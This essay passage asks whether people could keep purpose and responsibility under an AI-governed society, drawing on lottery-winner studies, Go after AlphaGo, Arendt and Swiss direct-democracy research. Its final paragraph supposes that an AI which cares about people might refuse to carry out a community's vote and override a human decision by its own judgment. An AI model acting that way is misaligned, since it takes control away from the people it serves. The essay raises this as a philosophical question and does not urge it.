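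Pensioners can also look back on decades of work, which someone born under a ruling AI could not do. Lottery winners are often younger, but most keep working. David Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish winners' annual earnings fell by only about 1.1% of the prize, or $1,100 a year after winning $100,000. In a later study, winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade afterwards. Unearned money therefore need not ruin people's lives. But most of the winners still had jobs and many of the prizes were too small to retire on, so we can't infer from these results how people would live without work.

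The board game Go offers a direct test of whether people lose interest in something once a machine does it better. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in the game's history, by four games to one. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later used a superhuman program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made over 71 years. After AlphaGo, professionals kept competing and learned from the machines. Their play improved markedly, and they tried new moves more often.

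The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that AI was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a dispute with South Korea's professional Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason. A player who wants to be the best in the world has lost more because of AI than one who enjoys a difficult game. Similarly, a mathematician who hoped to be the first to prove something might give up.

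The evidence from Go applies well to other games but much less well to work. Go was already a game before AlphaGo, and professionals kept their opponents, audiences and prize money afterward. In medicine, patients who can get a better doctor have little reason to keep seeing a worse one. Every group in these studies also lived in a society that still needed most people's work, so the studies don't show what would happen to a whole generation whose work nobody needed.

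### A share in the decisions

Many people already find their purpose in family, friendship, art and play, and take no part in politics beyond an occasional vote. A grandmother who spends her week with her grandchildren and her choir isn't obviously missing anything by never having sat on a council. If she is secure and the AI governs well, the life of games and company that Danaher describes might suit her well. His argument also allows for politics, since people without jobs would have more time for it.

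Danaher draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who valued *action*, meaning starting something new among other people, above labour and the making of things. He thinks games could provide this, because players can invent new moves in front of an audience of equals. But Arendt's main example was politics, where what people start also changes the world they share. A debating club would still offer speeches and an audience, but its members would decide nothing. Georgetown Global Dialogues' *Messy Utopias* argues that real utopias need constant human repair, and that people who leave the work of building a shared world to machines get trapped in somebody else's vision.

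Switzerland provides some evidence on whether a share in political decisions makes people happier, because its cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a vote on a law. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer compared about 6,000 residents and rated each canton's democratic rights from 1 to 6. For each extra point, the share of people who were completely satisfied with their lives was about 2.7 percentage points higher. The link was weaker among foreigners, who live under the same laws but can't vote on them. However, David Dorn and colleagues later found no robust link once they allowed for differences between language regions. Any effect on happiness is therefore probably small, and most people's contentment doesn't seem to depend on political power.

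But adults want more than contentment. A happy ten-year-old has friends, hobbies and people who love her, but her parents make every important decision. Hardly anyone would want to stay in her position for life, even with excellent parents. Part of growing up is taking responsibility for how things turn out for other people. The grandmother has this responsibility within her family, which may be why her life seems complete without politics. She would lose it if a superintelligence also raised the children, settled the quarrels and planned the care of the old.

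Most people could probably keep a personal purpose without a share in national decisions, but many would probably miss sharing responsibility for something. Helping to run a town or a school might be enough, if the AI didn't overrule its members' decisions. Alexander's discussion of Bostrom's idea of places where utopia doesn't apply, and where a mountain climber would run a real risk of death, suggests a suitable question for them. They would have to decide whether such places should exist, and whether a climber who has fallen into a crevasse may change his mind and call for rescue, which no forecast could settle for them. But if they voted against allowing rescue, their vote would count only if the AI let the climber die, and an AI that cared about people might be unwilling to do that.
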